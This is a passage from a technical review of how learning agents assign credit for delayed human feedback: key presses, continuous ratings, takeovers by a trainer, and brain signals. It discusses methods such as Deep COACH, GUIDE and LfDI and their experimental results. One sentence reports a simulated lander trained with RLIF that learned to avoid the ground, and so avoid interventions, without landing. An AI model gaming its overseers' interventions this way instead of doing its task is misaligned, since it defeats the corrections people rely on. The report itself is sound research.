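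With a decay of 0.35, the latest action in the window gets about 65% of the credit, the one before it 23% and the third 8%. The limit of 10 steps hardly matters, because the tenth has a weight below 0.0001.

Ending the window at each signal prevents any action from receiving credit from two signals, a limitation that Real-time COACH avoids. If the trainer praises a turn and, one step later, criticizes something that happened before the turn, the criticism can only reach the one step taken since the praise. This will happen more often with trainers who give frequent feedback or react slowly.

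Another problem is that the policy has changed since it produced the old windows. The agent therefore stores each action's probability at the time it was taken. When it reuses the step, it multiplies the gradient by the action's current probability divided by the old one. If the probability has risen from 0.4 to 0.8, this doubles the gradient. The theory behind this correction assumes random actions, but Deep COACH always takes the most probable one. Arumugam and colleagues accept this departure because random behavior would be hard for the trainer to follow and judge. Always taking the most probable action also removes the protection against misdirected feedback, which makes the shift more important.

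They also made several changes unrelated to timing. They first trained the image-processing layers on 10,000 pictures from the game, then kept those layers fixed. They also added a strong incentive to keep the action probabilities close to equal, so that a few feedback signals could change which action was most likely.

### The Minecraft results

Two of the paper's authors trained agents on two tasks in a 10-by-10 room with a gold block in the middle. In Goal Navigation, the agent had to walk to the block from a random starting point within 200 steps. In Perimeter Patrol, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. They ran Goal Navigation five times and Perimeter Patrol three times with each method. Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes.

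Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block reliably within a few episodes, though it needed a lot of feedback before its behavior began to change. In Perimeter Patrol it went around the room but stopped often. It sometimes forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also forgot at times, but it usually recovered after a few more updates. The original COACH, given the same preprocessed images, failed at both tasks and sometimes got stuck repeating one action regardless of feedback.

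One of Deep TAMER's faults does look like a credit problem. The algorithm spread each signal over actions from 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier, and the windows of successive signals overlapped. When the agent turned left and then right, feedback meant for one turn also went to the other, and the agent ended up switching back and forth between them. We would expect this kind of trouble from the alternating example, and Deep COACH's short, separate windows avoid most of the overlap.

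The length of a time step is unclear, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the one-step shift. Arumugam and colleagues describe a step as just over a second, but write in a footnote that they slowed the game to four actions per second, or 250 ms each. The longer figure fits the rest of the paper better. Perimeter Patrol lasted 500 steps, which at 250 ms each would take about two minutes, not 10 to 15 minutes. A 250 ms shift would also be too short for the calibrated trainer, whose delay averages 0.66 seconds including system latency.

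The comparison has similar limits to the TurtleBot study. The trainers knew the algorithms, and the researchers chose the settings through long, informal tuning and did not test Deep COACH with other shifts or decays. Deep COACH's better performance than Deep TAMER could come from treating feedback as an advantage, the incentive for near-equal action probabilities, or the credit windows.

### Traces since Deep COACH

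Deep COACH's stored windows avoided a difficulty that researchers have only recently begun to solve. Until a few years ago, the conventional view was that running traces did not work with neural networks, according to *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026). One obstacle is that popular training methods such as Adam give every weight its own step size and keep changing it. Elelimy and White prove that the step size has to go into the trace along with each gradient. The obvious approach, multiplying the finished trace by the latest step size, gives old actions the wrong amount of credit. The error grows with the size of the trace and with how quickly the step sizes change.

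Anyone who runs Real-time COACH on a neural network with Adam would make this mistake, and it would affect the long trace most. A constant step size avoids it. So does Deep COACH's method of recalculating each trace from stored steps, because all the gradients then enter the update together. Elelimy and White's solution, a new optimizer called FSD, did better than naively applied Adam on simulated robots and simplified Atari games. Those tasks used rewards computed by code, so nobody has shown the same benefit with a human trainer's feedback.

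Researchers are also using traces on physical robots again. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes robots that learned from scratch to reach for targets or navigate a room, using each experience only once, but notes that walking on four legs and manipulating objects are still hard to learn this way. The successes are encouraging for interactive training, where an agent should respond to a button press right away.

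Recent work with human feedback has mostly used methods other than eligibility traces. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), a method that combines feedback with recorded demonstrations, credits each signal to a window of past actions. In a navigation task, the success rate was 69% with a 300 ms window, 71% with 600 ms and 76% with 1,000 ms. The standard deviations were around 45 percentage points over five runs, so these figures don't show that the longer window was better. In GUIDE, a real-time training framework that *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on, trainers give feedback as a continuous value instead of pressing a key. GUIDE adds this feedback to the task's own reward and trains a model to predict the feedback, so that learning can continue after the trainer leaves.

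## Continuous ratings, and estimating the lag from the data

A trainer with two keys gives no feedback most of the time. With other interfaces, she rates the agent continuously, so every time step has a rating. This produces one curve for the agent's behavior and another for the trainer's ratings, and the ratings lag behind the behavior. If the lag were constant, shifting the rating curve back by that amount would solve the timing problem.

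In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) built a training system that assumes the trainer's delay is constant. The trainer hovers a mouse over a scale from −1 to +1, and the system takes a rating about every half second. They argue that the assumption is reasonable in this setting and removes the need for a credit calculation like TAMER's. They moved all ratings two seconds earlier in a bowling game and one second earlier in two maze tasks, because these shifts had worked best when they tried the system themselves. But they also write that the delay varies between people and environments.

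### The GUIDE study

Fifty adults who knew nothing about the algorithms rated agents for up to 10 minutes on each task. In Find Treasure, the agent had at most 15 seconds to reach a treasure in a maze it could only partly see. In Hide-and-Seek, it chased a hider that moved away when the agent came close. The agent learned from both the ratings and the task's reward, using DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions, with γ = 0.99. After the trainer left, the feedback model supplied the ratings for another 10 minutes.

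In the two maze tasks, the agents' success rates were up to 30% higher than those of DDPG without human feedback, and they matched its final performance in half the time. They also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

This is strong evidence that ordinary people can train agents with continuous ratings. We can learn little from it about the constant delay, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare different shifts. Their version of Deep TAMER also differed in that it used separate positive and negative signals and did not learn from the task's reward.

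An agent that looks ahead, like the DQN in the Maze experiment, passes some late feedback back to the right action, which hides errors from a shift that is too short. If the shift is too long, the rating lands on a step before the judged action, and that action gets nothing from it. A shift that is slightly too short is therefore safer for such an agent than one that is too long.

One result counts against using the same delay for everyone. Before training, each person took a reflex test, clicking as soon as the screen changed color. People with faster reflexes trained better Hide-and-Seek agents, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because these people's ratings matched the agent's actions more closely. The faster people may also have been more attentive, but if the explanation is right, using a separate delay for each person should have helped the slower ones.

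### Is the lag of a continuous rating constant?

A rating that never stops still has to change when the trainer's opinion changes, and how quickly she notices depends on what happened. Suppose she starts moving the mouse half a second after noticing that her opinion differs from the current rating by 0.2. If the agent suddenly drives into a wall, she notices at once and the lag is 0.5 seconds. If it drifts off course and her opinion falls by 0.2 per second, she takes another second to notice, so the lag is 1.5 seconds. In general,

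lag = reaction time + smallest noticeable change ÷ rate of change

A constant shift of one second matches the average lag here, but it places criticism of the crash half a second before the crash and leaves criticism of the drift half a second late. Real trainers may behave differently, for instance by anticipating a steady drift, but the lag would still depend on the event.

The best measurements of this lag come from research on emotion. To train programs that recognize emotions, researchers ask people to watch recorded conversations and continuously rate how calm or active a speaker is (activation, also called arousal) and how negative or positive (valence). Mariooryad and Busso (2015), in *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, picked five moments of clearly expressed emotion and measured by hand how long six raters took to respond. The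 average was 3.18 seconds for activation and 3.45 for valence, but individual responses ranged from 0.84 to 9.92 seconds. One rater responded to one event in under a second and to another in 6.7 seconds.

For activation, the lag varied more between events than between people. The standard deviation of one person's lags across events averaged 1.73 seconds, compared with 1.30 seconds for different people's lags on the same event. Correcting for each trainer's average lag would therefore still leave the lag varying between events. Five events are a small sample, but Mariooryad and Busso also say that the lag depends partly on whether a change is sudden or a long-term shift.

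Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, trained networks to predict ratings from speech while limiting the delay the networks could use. For speech as a whole, predictions improved until the limit reached 7.5 seconds. For laughter, they got considerably worse once the limit passed 2.5 seconds for arousal or 1.5 seconds for valence. This suggests that raters respond faster to laughter, which is easy to recognize, although nobody timed them directly.

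These lags are too long to copy into a robot's settings, because people take longer to judge a stranger's mood from a conversation than to see a robot turn the wrong way. But the lag probably varies in robot feedback too. As with naive matching, the harm from a timing error depends on how long good or bad behavior lasts compared with the error.

Continuous ratings also have an ambiguity that key presses lack. When the mouse stays at +0.6, the trainer may still approve or may have looked away. GUIDE keeps adding +0.6 to the reward in either case.

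### Turning ratings into comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* uses the ratings from the same 50 people but addresses a different problem, the change in people's standards during training. A trainer may praise an agent for exploring at first and later criticize the same behavior because she now expects the agent to head for the treasure. A feedback model trained to reproduce the ratings has to fit both judgments.

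The method therefore keeps only comparisons between nearby ratings. It takes 10 consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and compares the behavior behind each one with that behind every other, which gives 45 pairs. In each pair, the behavior with the higher rating is the preferred one, unless the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the rating range, in which case the pair is a tie. The feedback model gives each short stretch of behavior a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit the preferences through the formula

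P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Raising all the ratings in a window by the same amount changes none of the preferences, so slow changes in the trainer's standards have little effect on them.

A second version, called Voting, trains one such model for each of the 50 people. All 50 models then vote on every pair, and the share of votes becomes the label used to train a final model.

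Both versions start from agents already trained with GUIDE and replace only the model that takes over when the person leaves. With ratings from the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, the single-person version beat GUIDE in all three tasks. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Voting did best in both groups, and in the two maze tasks it beat an agent trained on a reward designed by experts. Removing either the five-second windows or the ties made the results worse.

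None of these experiments varied the shift, and we have no good reason to expect comparisons to make the method less sensitive to it. Suppose the agent behaves badly for five steps and then well for five, and the ratings are still two steps late after the shift. The first two good steps then have bad ratings, so two of the 10 ratings are wrong. But 16 of the 45 comparisons are wrong, because 10 pairs of a good and a bad step become ties and six pairs of good steps are no longer tied. If the agent switched between good and bad every two steps, every comparison between a good and a bad step would be backwards.

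The windows may even make the problem worse. A window where the rating stays the same contains only ties, so the model learns which behavior is better only from windows where the rating changes, which are the ones where a timing error does damage. Voting should help when some trainers are faster than the assumed delay and others slower, since their errors partly cancel, but it can't help if nearly everyone is slower.

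### Sliding the ratings against the behavior

A builder can estimate the shift from the recorded ratings. For each candidate shift, the builder pairs every rating with the behavior that came that long before it, trains a feedback model on some of the sessions, and tests how well it predicts the ratings in the others. The estimate is the shift whose model predicts best. The method also works for key presses, though they provide far fewer data points. Unlike calibration with planted events, it needs no extra session with the trainer.

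Khorram and colleagues did this with two collections of recorded conversations. They tried shifts from 0 to 6 seconds in steps of 0.4 seconds, trained a small network for each, and tested it on speakers whose ratings were not used to choose its settings. They scored the predictions by concordance correlation, which is 1 when predictions and ratings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Predictions improved up to a shift of 2.4 seconds for arousal and 2 seconds for valence. For valence, shifts between 2 and 3.2 seconds did equally well, so no single value was best.

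Several precautions make the estimate more trustworthy.

- The test data should be whole sessions or episodes. Ratings half a second apart are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training data in the test set.
- Every shift should face the same test ratings. Otherwise a longer shift drops the first seconds of each episode and may look better only because those seconds are hard to predict.
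- The feedback model should see only a short stretch of behavior. A model that sees the last five seconds can find the relevant moment by itself, and then every shift will look about equally good.
- The agent's policy should stay fixed during the recording. If the agent learns from the ratings, they influence its later behavior, which can make the wrong shift look good.

It also helps to test a few negative shifts, which pair each rating with behavior that came after it. If one of them fits best, either the trainer is anticipating the agent or something is wrong with the data. In Khorram and colleagues' experiments, networks that started with a negative delay tended to move to a positive one, as expected if the delay reflects reaction time.

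Mariooryad and Busso slid the curves without training a prediction model. They measured how much information the ratings and the speaker's facial movements shared at each shift from 0 to 15 seconds. For a single facial measurement that has a correlation of ρ with the rating, this *mutual information* is

−½ log(1 − ρ²)

if both follow bell-shaped distributions. It is zero when the two are unrelated and grows as the correlation gets stronger in either direction. They used 23 facial measurements together and, to favor short delays, took the first peak in the curve. Their paper also gives the delays from an older method that looks for the strongest correlation.

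| Recordings | How the lag was found | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMAINE, five clear events | Timing by hand | 3.18 s | 3.45 s |
| SEMAINE, whole collection | First peak in mutual information with the face | 5.44 s | 4.08 s |
| SEMAINE | Strongest correlation with the face | 3.95 s | 3.08 s |
| RECOLA and SEWA | Best predictions from speech | 2.4 s | 2.0 s |

The first three rows come from the same collection of recordings, but their lag estimates for arousal differ by more than two seconds. A sliding estimate therefore depends on the method as well as on the people.

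The exact lag may not matter much. Mariooryad and Busso trained programs to sort stretches of speech into emotional categories, and correcting for the lag raised accuracy by more than 7% on average. In one test, which used facial movements to sort the stretches into two groups by activation and valence together, accuracy was 55.8% without correction, 63.0% with the estimated shift, and 63.1% with a fixed three-second shift. Across all the tests, accuracy did not differ significantly between the estimated shifts and the three-second shift, because the mutual information hardly changed between three seconds and its peak.

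A builder can take the same approach. If predictions are equally good over a wide range of shifts, any value in that range will do, though the short end is safer for an agent that looks ahead. If predictions peak in a narrow range, the shift matters and is worth checking with planted events whose timing is known. *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022) describes a task that used six laughs of known timing to measure each rater's average delay, which was then used to correct the rest of that person's ratings.

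### Letting the lag vary

Since the lag depends on the event, a program could learn a different shift for each kind of event. Khorram and colleagues built a network that sorts moments of speech into overlapping groups and learns a separate delay for each. It needed at least eight groups for arousal and 16 for valence to perform best. But the network also predicts ratings differently for each group, so some of the improvement may come from a more flexible model rather than the extra delays.

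Learning a delay this way is also less reliable than trying every value. When the network was limited to one delay, starting at a random value between 0 and 20 seconds, 45% to 80% of runs ended between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the data. That range agreed with the search. The other runs got stuck outside it, so it makes sense to train several times and compare the results.

Alisamir, Ringeval and Portet (2022), in *Dynamic Time-Alignment of Dimensional Annotations of Emotion Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the lag correction vary over time. They trained two networks together, one to adjust the ratings and one to predict the adjusted ratings from the sound. A penalty keeps the adjusted curve similar in shape to the original. On one collection of recordings, the correlation between the ratings and a basic feature of the sound rose from 0.221 to 0.484 for arousal and from 0.069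 to 0.283 for valence.

Those increases are less impressive than they look, because the first network is trained to make the ratings easier to predict from sound, which it could do by correcting their timing or by changing their values. Agreement between raters is a fairer test, and the results were mixed. For arousal, agreement rose from 0.48 to 0.53 on the French recordings but fell from 0.11 to 0.05 on the Hungarian ones, where the raters had agreed least initially.

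### Updating credit with the feedback model

The feedback model can also help decide which action a single key press was about. Suppose the trainer presses "bad" and the delay distribution gives two earlier actions credits of 0.6 and 0.4. If the first action was plainly good and the second plainly bad, she was probably judging the second, even though the timing favors the first. TAMER and Deep TAMER don't use this evidence. *Deep TAMER* describes its credits as a "prior belief" about what the trainer meant, and the agent never revises them.

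Bayes' rule gives the revision. The agent multiplies each step's credit by the probability, according to the feedback model, that the trainer would give this signal for that step. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

updated credit for step i = cᵢqᵢ ÷ (c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + …)

where cᵢ is the credit from the delay distribution and qᵢ the predicted probability of the signal. If the model gives negative feedback a probability of 0.1 for the first action and 0.9 for the second, the calculation is

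first action: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and 0.06 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.14

second action: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and 0.36 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.86

The second action now gets most of the credit. The agent trains the feedback model with these credits, uses the improved model to update the credits, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. Statisticians call this procedure *expectation-maximization*.

It blurs neighboring actions together less than individual fitting with fixed credits does, because a "bad" hardly affects an action that the model already predicts the trainer likes. In effect, it estimates the same judgments as aggregate fitting. If q is the probability that the trainer presses "bad" at all, rather than the probability that a press is negative, the calculation also allows for trainers who comment more often on mistakes.

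**The feedback model can reinforce its own mistakes.** Suppose it has the two actions the wrong way round, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The same "bad" then gives the first action a credit of 0.93 and the second 0.07. The model trains on a label that matches its error, so the error carries into the next update.

As with aggregate fitting, more data does not help if the two actions always occur together and timing always splits the credit between them in the same way, here 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second. The trainer likes the first action and dislikes the second, so 40% of her signals are negative. The table shows where repeated updating ends up when feedback is unlimited.

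| | Probability of "bad" for the first action | Probability of "bad" for the second action |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer's true judgments | 0 | 1 |
| Result when starting from 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Result when starting from 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

All three rows predict that 40% of the signals will be negative, so the feedback can't distinguish between them. Comparing the updated credits with the delay distribution wouldn't reveal the error either, because the credits still average 0.6 and 0.4 in both results.

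Variation in timing does reveal it. If some presses come later, so that the credits are 0.2 and 0.8, 80% of those presses will be negative, and only the true judgments fit both kinds of press. With a separate value for each action and a correct delay distribution, repeated updating then reaches the right answer from almost any starting point. This isn't guaranteed with a neural network. Also, once the model predicts "bad" for a good action, the agent stops taking that action, so the trainer gets no chance to praise it.

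A careful builder would therefore first train the model with credits based on timing alone, and start updating the credits only once the model predicts held-out feedback well. Keeping the predicted probabilities between, say, 0.1 and 0.9 prevents one signal from shifting all the credit. Planted events test the updating directly, because the builder knows their targets and can check whether credit moves toward or away from them.

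There seems to be no published test of this kind of updating with people who train an agent by pressing keys. The closest work is on programs that detect events in recorded data. In *Learning Time Series Detection Models from Temporally Imprecise Labels* (2016), Adams and Marlin treated the true time of each human label as unknown and estimated it together with the detector. On mobile health research data, this worked significantly better than trusting the recorded times, and also better than training on labels that people had realigned by hand. In *Learning Time Series Segmentation Models from Temporally Imprecise Labels* (2018), they used the trained model to correct rough labels for when one activity changed to another.

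These results show that a model can improve the timing of the labels it learns from, but what the model learned did not affect the recordings. An agent in training changes its behavior based on what it learns, so its mistakes can persist. Zhu and colleagues come closer to that situation with a learned cost function that infers which actions led a person to take control.

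## When the person takes over late

A trainer who can operate the agent herself can give feedback without pressing keys for "good" and "bad". When the agent goes wrong, she can take control, steer it out of trouble and hand control back. Such an *intervention* shows the agent what to do from that point on. Its timing is also feedback, because she would not have taken over if the agent had been doing well. Like a key press, this feedback comes after the behavior it applies to, but it is always negative.

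HG-DAgger, a common method for learning from interventions, trains an agent to copy the trainer's actions without accounting for when the trainer took over. Zhu and colleagues' humanoid therefore learned from late interventions how to recover from mistakes but not how to avoid them.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example where this kind of copying can fail completely. An agent chooses left or right at a junction. Going left takes it to a second junction, where the trainer always takes over and turns left. Once the agent copies her perfectly there, it has no copying error left to reduce, so it may keep going left at the first junction and need her help every time. To learn to go right, it has to treat the intervention as evidence against its earlier choice.

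### Slow reactions and deliberate waiting

A trainer may take over late because she looked away, or because she needed time to notice the error and reach the controls. She may also have seen the error at once and waited to see whether the agent would recover. Zhu and colleagues report both slow reactions and deliberate waiting among people supervising simulated cars, and some interventions came too late to prevent a crash.

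A slow reaction depends mostly on the trainer, so a builder can measure it with planted errors and model it much like the delay of a key press. Deliberate waiting also depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the trainer takes over once the agent's errors add up to 1. She takes over after five steps if each step adds 0.2, and after 25 steps if each adds 0.04. She is also judging the actions during the wait, because the agent could have made the intervention unnecessary by correcting itself at any point. If the agent recovers, she never takes over, and the original mistake gets no negative signal.

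Trainers probably wait more often as training goes on and they come to trust the agent. Waiting may also explain a finding in *Q-OIL* (2026), in which eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot made less progress just before interventions than at other times, so people tended to take over when it stalled. A stall takes time to recognize, and often no single action causes it.

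Few studies have measured how long people take to intervene. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) reports an average delay of about two seconds, or 15 robot actions, when an operator supervised a robot arm. That is well above the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds that designers often assume for a key press. But each task had only one operator, and the average doesn't separate time spent reacting from time spent waiting.

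A builder could separate the trainer's reaction time from deliberate waiting by planting two kinds of error in a simulation. Some should be so abrupt that she has no reason to wait, and the agent should correct the others by itself after a second or two. Her delay in taking over after the abrupt errors measures her reaction time. If she often doesn't take over for the others, much of her lateness in ordinary training is probably deliberate.

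### Marking the steps before an intervention as bad

In Spencer and colleagues' method, when the trainer takes over, the agent marks its steps in a short window before that moment as bad and its earlier steps as good enough. It then learns a cost for each action in each state, and always picks the action with the lowest cost. Bad steps should cost more than a set threshold, and good-enough steps should cost less. In states where the trainer was in control, her action should cost less than any alternative.

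They tested the rule on a one-tenth-scale car, with a window of 15 steps. They chose this length because the car planned 15 steps ahead, about three meters, so it could have made a bad plan up to 15 steps before the trainer took over. They expected her reaction time to be much shorter than the window.

With a human trainer, the car using the window rule needed 1,120 steps of practice on a right turn, including 311 by the trainer, before it consistently avoided collisions. HG-DAgger needed only 560, including 223 by the trainer, but its final steering was much jerkier, probably because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries. In simulation, with a program as the trainer, the window rule needed fewer steps than any other method tested.

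**Choosing the window.** Suppose a robot makes a mistake that lasts three steps, then acts reasonably for ten steps until the trainer takes over. The table shows which steps different windows would mark as bad.

| Length of window | Mistaken steps marked bad | Innocent steps marked bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0 of 3 | 5 |
| 15 steps | 3 of 3 | 12 |
| 30 steps | 3 of 3 | 27 |

The short window misses the mistake and labels it good enough. The longest window would still include the mistake if the trainer reacted much more slowly, but nine-tenths of the steps it marks are not mistakes.

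The harm depends on how often the trainer takes over. Ordinary actions, such as driving straight, also occur far from any intervention, where they count as good enough. A 30-step window marks about 9% of ordinary actions as bad if the trainer intervenes once every 300 steps, but 73% if the trainer intervenes once every 40 steps, as might happen early in training. The window marks failed attempts to recover as bad even more often, because they occur almost only before interventions.

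Spencer and colleagues expected a badly chosen window, at worst, to reduce performance to about the level of HG-DAgger. Zhu and colleagues had less success with the rule when interventions were late. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Marking the whole 30-step window as bad performed poorly, and so did treating every step outside the window as good. They settled on labeling steps as good only if they lie outside the 30-step window.

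Liu and colleagues' system, Sirius, learns by copying both the trainer's actions and the robot's own. It gives zero weight to the 15 robot actions before each intervention and half of the total weight to the interventions. If one of those 15 actions wasn't a mistake, the robot just loses one example to copy, whereas Spencer and colleagues' rule teaches the agent to avoid that action. But Sirius doesn't learn to avoid actual mistakes either, because it only stops copying them.

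When Liu and colleagues treated these actions as ordinary robot data instead of leaving them out, performance fell in both simulated tasks. They set the window to the operator's average reaction time, so some mistakes must have begun before it, and the robot would have copied those.

### Learning from delayed interventions

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), tries to work out which actions in a long window led the trainer to take over. It assumes that every action has a cost and that she takes over when the total for the last 30 steps or so passes a threshold:

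c₁ + c₂ + … + c₃₀ > α

Here cᵢ is the cost of the action at step i, and α is the amount of error the trainer tolerates. A trainer who is distracted or willing to wait has a high α. This threshold describes waiting better than it describes slow reactions, because a slow reaction delays an intervention by an amount of time rather than an amount of error.

The agent can observe neither the costs nor the threshold, so the trainer rates each intervention afterwards on a four-point scale:

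1. The agent had made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
2. It had made a serious mistake that would cause a crash within 10 steps, had slowed down a lot, or had missed a clear opportunity to complete the task.
3. It was about to fail unless someone acted immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the trainer took over but could not prevent the failure.

The scale measures how bad the situation had become rather than how many seconds had passed, because people are often inaccurate when giving exact numbers. The trainer can supply the ratings once all the driving is done.

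The ratings determine which stretches of behavior LfDI can compare. If a 30-step segment ended in an intervention rated 3, its total cost was more than 3. If another segment had a threshold of 3 or lower and no intervention, its cost was at most 3, so the first segment was worse. An attentive trainer might stop a segment with a cost of 1.2, while a distracted one lets a segment with a cost of 2.5 continue. Without ratings, the stopped segment could wrongly be judged worse, but LfDI does not compare the two.

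It learns the costs from these comparisons with the formula that *Pref-GUIDE* uses for preferences. Each segment's score is the sum of the predicted costs of its steps, so ordinary actions largely cancel out when two segments are compared. Suppose segment A has 27 ordinary actions and three mistaken ones, and segment B has 30 ordinary actions. Their totals differ by three times the difference between the costs of a mistake and an ordinary action. Training therefore raises the predicted cost of the mistake and lowers that of the ordinary action, even though 27 ordinary actions came shortly before an intervention. A failed recovery that always follows the mistake would not cancel out, because the comparisons could not separate it from the mistake.

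The comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the costs, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change how segments of equal length compare. LfDI sets the level by adding random noise to the trainer's own actions and training the cost function to predict the size of the noise, so an unchanged action by the trainer has a cost of about zero. Finally, the agent trains its policy to copy the trainer in the states where she had control and to choose low-cost actions in all states.

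### How well LfDI worked

People acted as trainers in three simulated driving tasks. The table gives the *termination rate*, the share of episodes that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Window rule, as modified by Zhu and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
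| Cost function trained only on noisy versions of the trainer's actions | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

On the highway, LfDI's cars also drove much farther, averaging 928 units compared with 510 for HG-DAgger and 130 for the window rule. Zhu and colleagues attribute the window rule's failure to its assumption that behavior is good if no intervention follows it. When trainers are late, the rule treats a lot of dangerous driving as good. LfDI's advantage was much smaller at the intersection, where it completed the left turn about as often as HG-DAgger. The highway task also had the most data, over 2,200 interventions.

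LfDI also learned from drives without a trainer, in which every failure automatically got a rating of 4. Leaving out these drives in a further highway test raised the termination rate to 0.50, still far below the 0.84 of the cost function that learned only from noisy actions. So most of the improvement seems to come from comparing segments by intervention and lateness. Asking for preferences between pairs of recorded segments, with at least as many questions as there were interventions, gave a termination rate of 0.83.

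Accurate ratings matter too. The researchers gave people a target level of lateness, which rose as the agent improved, to imitate growing trust. When they used this target instead of the trainer's own rating, the termination rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. Even these imprecise ratings helped, but a builder who doesn't ask trainers for ratings loses nearly half of the improvement over HG-DAgger.

The Humanoid task was too difficult for people to control, so a program took over instead. Long delays had cut HG-DAgger's reward on this task from 4,165 to 3,343. LfDI reached a reward of 3,863 from the data with the longest delays, recovering about 63% of the loss. But the cost function learned only from noisy actions reached 3,587 without using the timing. The standard deviations were over 300. The program also took over exactly as LfDI assumes, by adding up errors until they passed a threshold.

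The driving results are better evidence because real people decided when to take over. But they come from a two-dimensional simulator, and people took over late partly because they were told to. Zhu and colleagues did not measure reaction times or vary the delay in the driving tasks, so we can't tell how late a trainer has to be before LfDI is worth the extra questions.

### Penalizing the intervention itself

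A reinforcement learning agent can learn without the window or the ratings. In a method called RLIF, the agent receives −1 when the trainer takes over and 0 at every other step, and it learns which earlier actions tend to lead to the penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) tested RLIF with a program that stopped the agent a fixed number of steps after detecting a mistake.

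RLIF succeeded in 62% of episodes without a delay, in 27% to 46% with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and in only 1% with a delay of 32 steps. Pronovost and colleagues attribute the decline to credit assignment. A likely reason is that the agent's current state doesn't indicate that an intervention is already on its way, so the agent learns to avoid the states where interventions arrive rather than the action that caused them. Discounting can't explain the decline, because with the γ of 0.98 or 0.99 in their experiments, a penalty 32 steps away still counts for 52% to 72% of its size.

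Pronovost and colleagues' own method, RIFT, succeeded in at least 99% of episodes at every delay up to 64 steps. It starts from a policy that has learned part of the task from demonstrations, and it penalizes the agent for departing from that policy. The penalty probably limits the damage from misplaced credit without correcting the credit assignment. RIFT depends on a useful starting policy. When it started from one that contained no information beyond the interventions, it hardly improved, even without a delay.

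An agent can avoid interventions without doing its task, and the starting policy helps with this problem too. In one experiment, the program intervened only when a simulated lunar lander descended too fast near the ground. The agent trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, while the one trained with RIFT learned to land.

### Correcting the actions around an intervention

Some methods edit the recording so that the correction starts earlier. *Learning from Interventions using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2019) shows a simulated car that had left its lane several images before the trainer steered it back. The method interpolates the trainer's correction back over some of the steps before it. It also trains the car to predict where it should be a set number of steps later, using the positions it actually reached as examples. For a step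 just before an intervention, the example can be a position the car reached after the trainer corrected its course.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to a system that controls a car's speed. When a driver presses the gas or brake, the system records the new speeds and stretches them backward along the road by half the length of the intervention, up to three seconds. If the driver presses the gas for four seconds at a roughly steady speed, the adjustment begins two seconds before the press. The system then averages these speeds with its original plan, because drivers tend to overreact as well as react late.

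In a driving simulator, 43 people intervened significantly less often with this system than with one that did not learn, and they were more satisfied. We can't tell how much the stretching contributed, because the study did not test the system without it. Mistakes are also easy to correct in this setting. The system learns speeds for particular places on a route, so if it moves an adjustment too far back, the driver can correct it on the next trip.

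The trainer's actions may need correcting too. In the *Q-OIL* study, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. People also slow down for fine adjustments when they operate a robot remotely, and a robot that copies them exactly will learn to move slowly. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) avoids this by teaching the robot to follow the operator's path at the robot's usual pace.

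*Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) corrects the robot's earlier actions without using the timing of interventions. As training continues, newer versions of the policy generate actions for old situations in which the trainer did not take over. The method keeps a new action only if several versions agree on it, and uses it as the center of a range of acceptable actions. With the same amount of human feedback, the robot succeeded 80% of the time on a tomato-picking task, compared with 40% for a method that learned only from the trainer's corrections.

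This could repair a mistake made long before the trainer took over, since it doesn't require identifying when the mistake began. But the newer versions still have to learn the better action. If every correction came late, their training data would contain many recoveries and few examples of avoiding the mistake, and they could all choose the same wrong action.

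## Faces and brain signals as feedback

A person who sees a robot make a mistake may frown, and her brain responds to it whether or not she wants to report it. Some researchers use these reactions as feedback, so the trainer doesn't have to press anything. This matters most for people who have difficulty moving or speaking.

Facial and brain reactions differ in timing. A brain response can begin before the trainer has decided anything, a change in blood flow takes seconds to build up, and a frown may start before the mistake is complete. Because the recording is continuous, the system has to detect a reaction before it can work out which action caused it.

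### Brain responses to mistakes

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When someone notices a mistake, the recording shows a wave called an *error-related potential*. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* reports that this wave usually has a negative peak after 80 to 300 ms and a positive peak after 200 to 500 ms.

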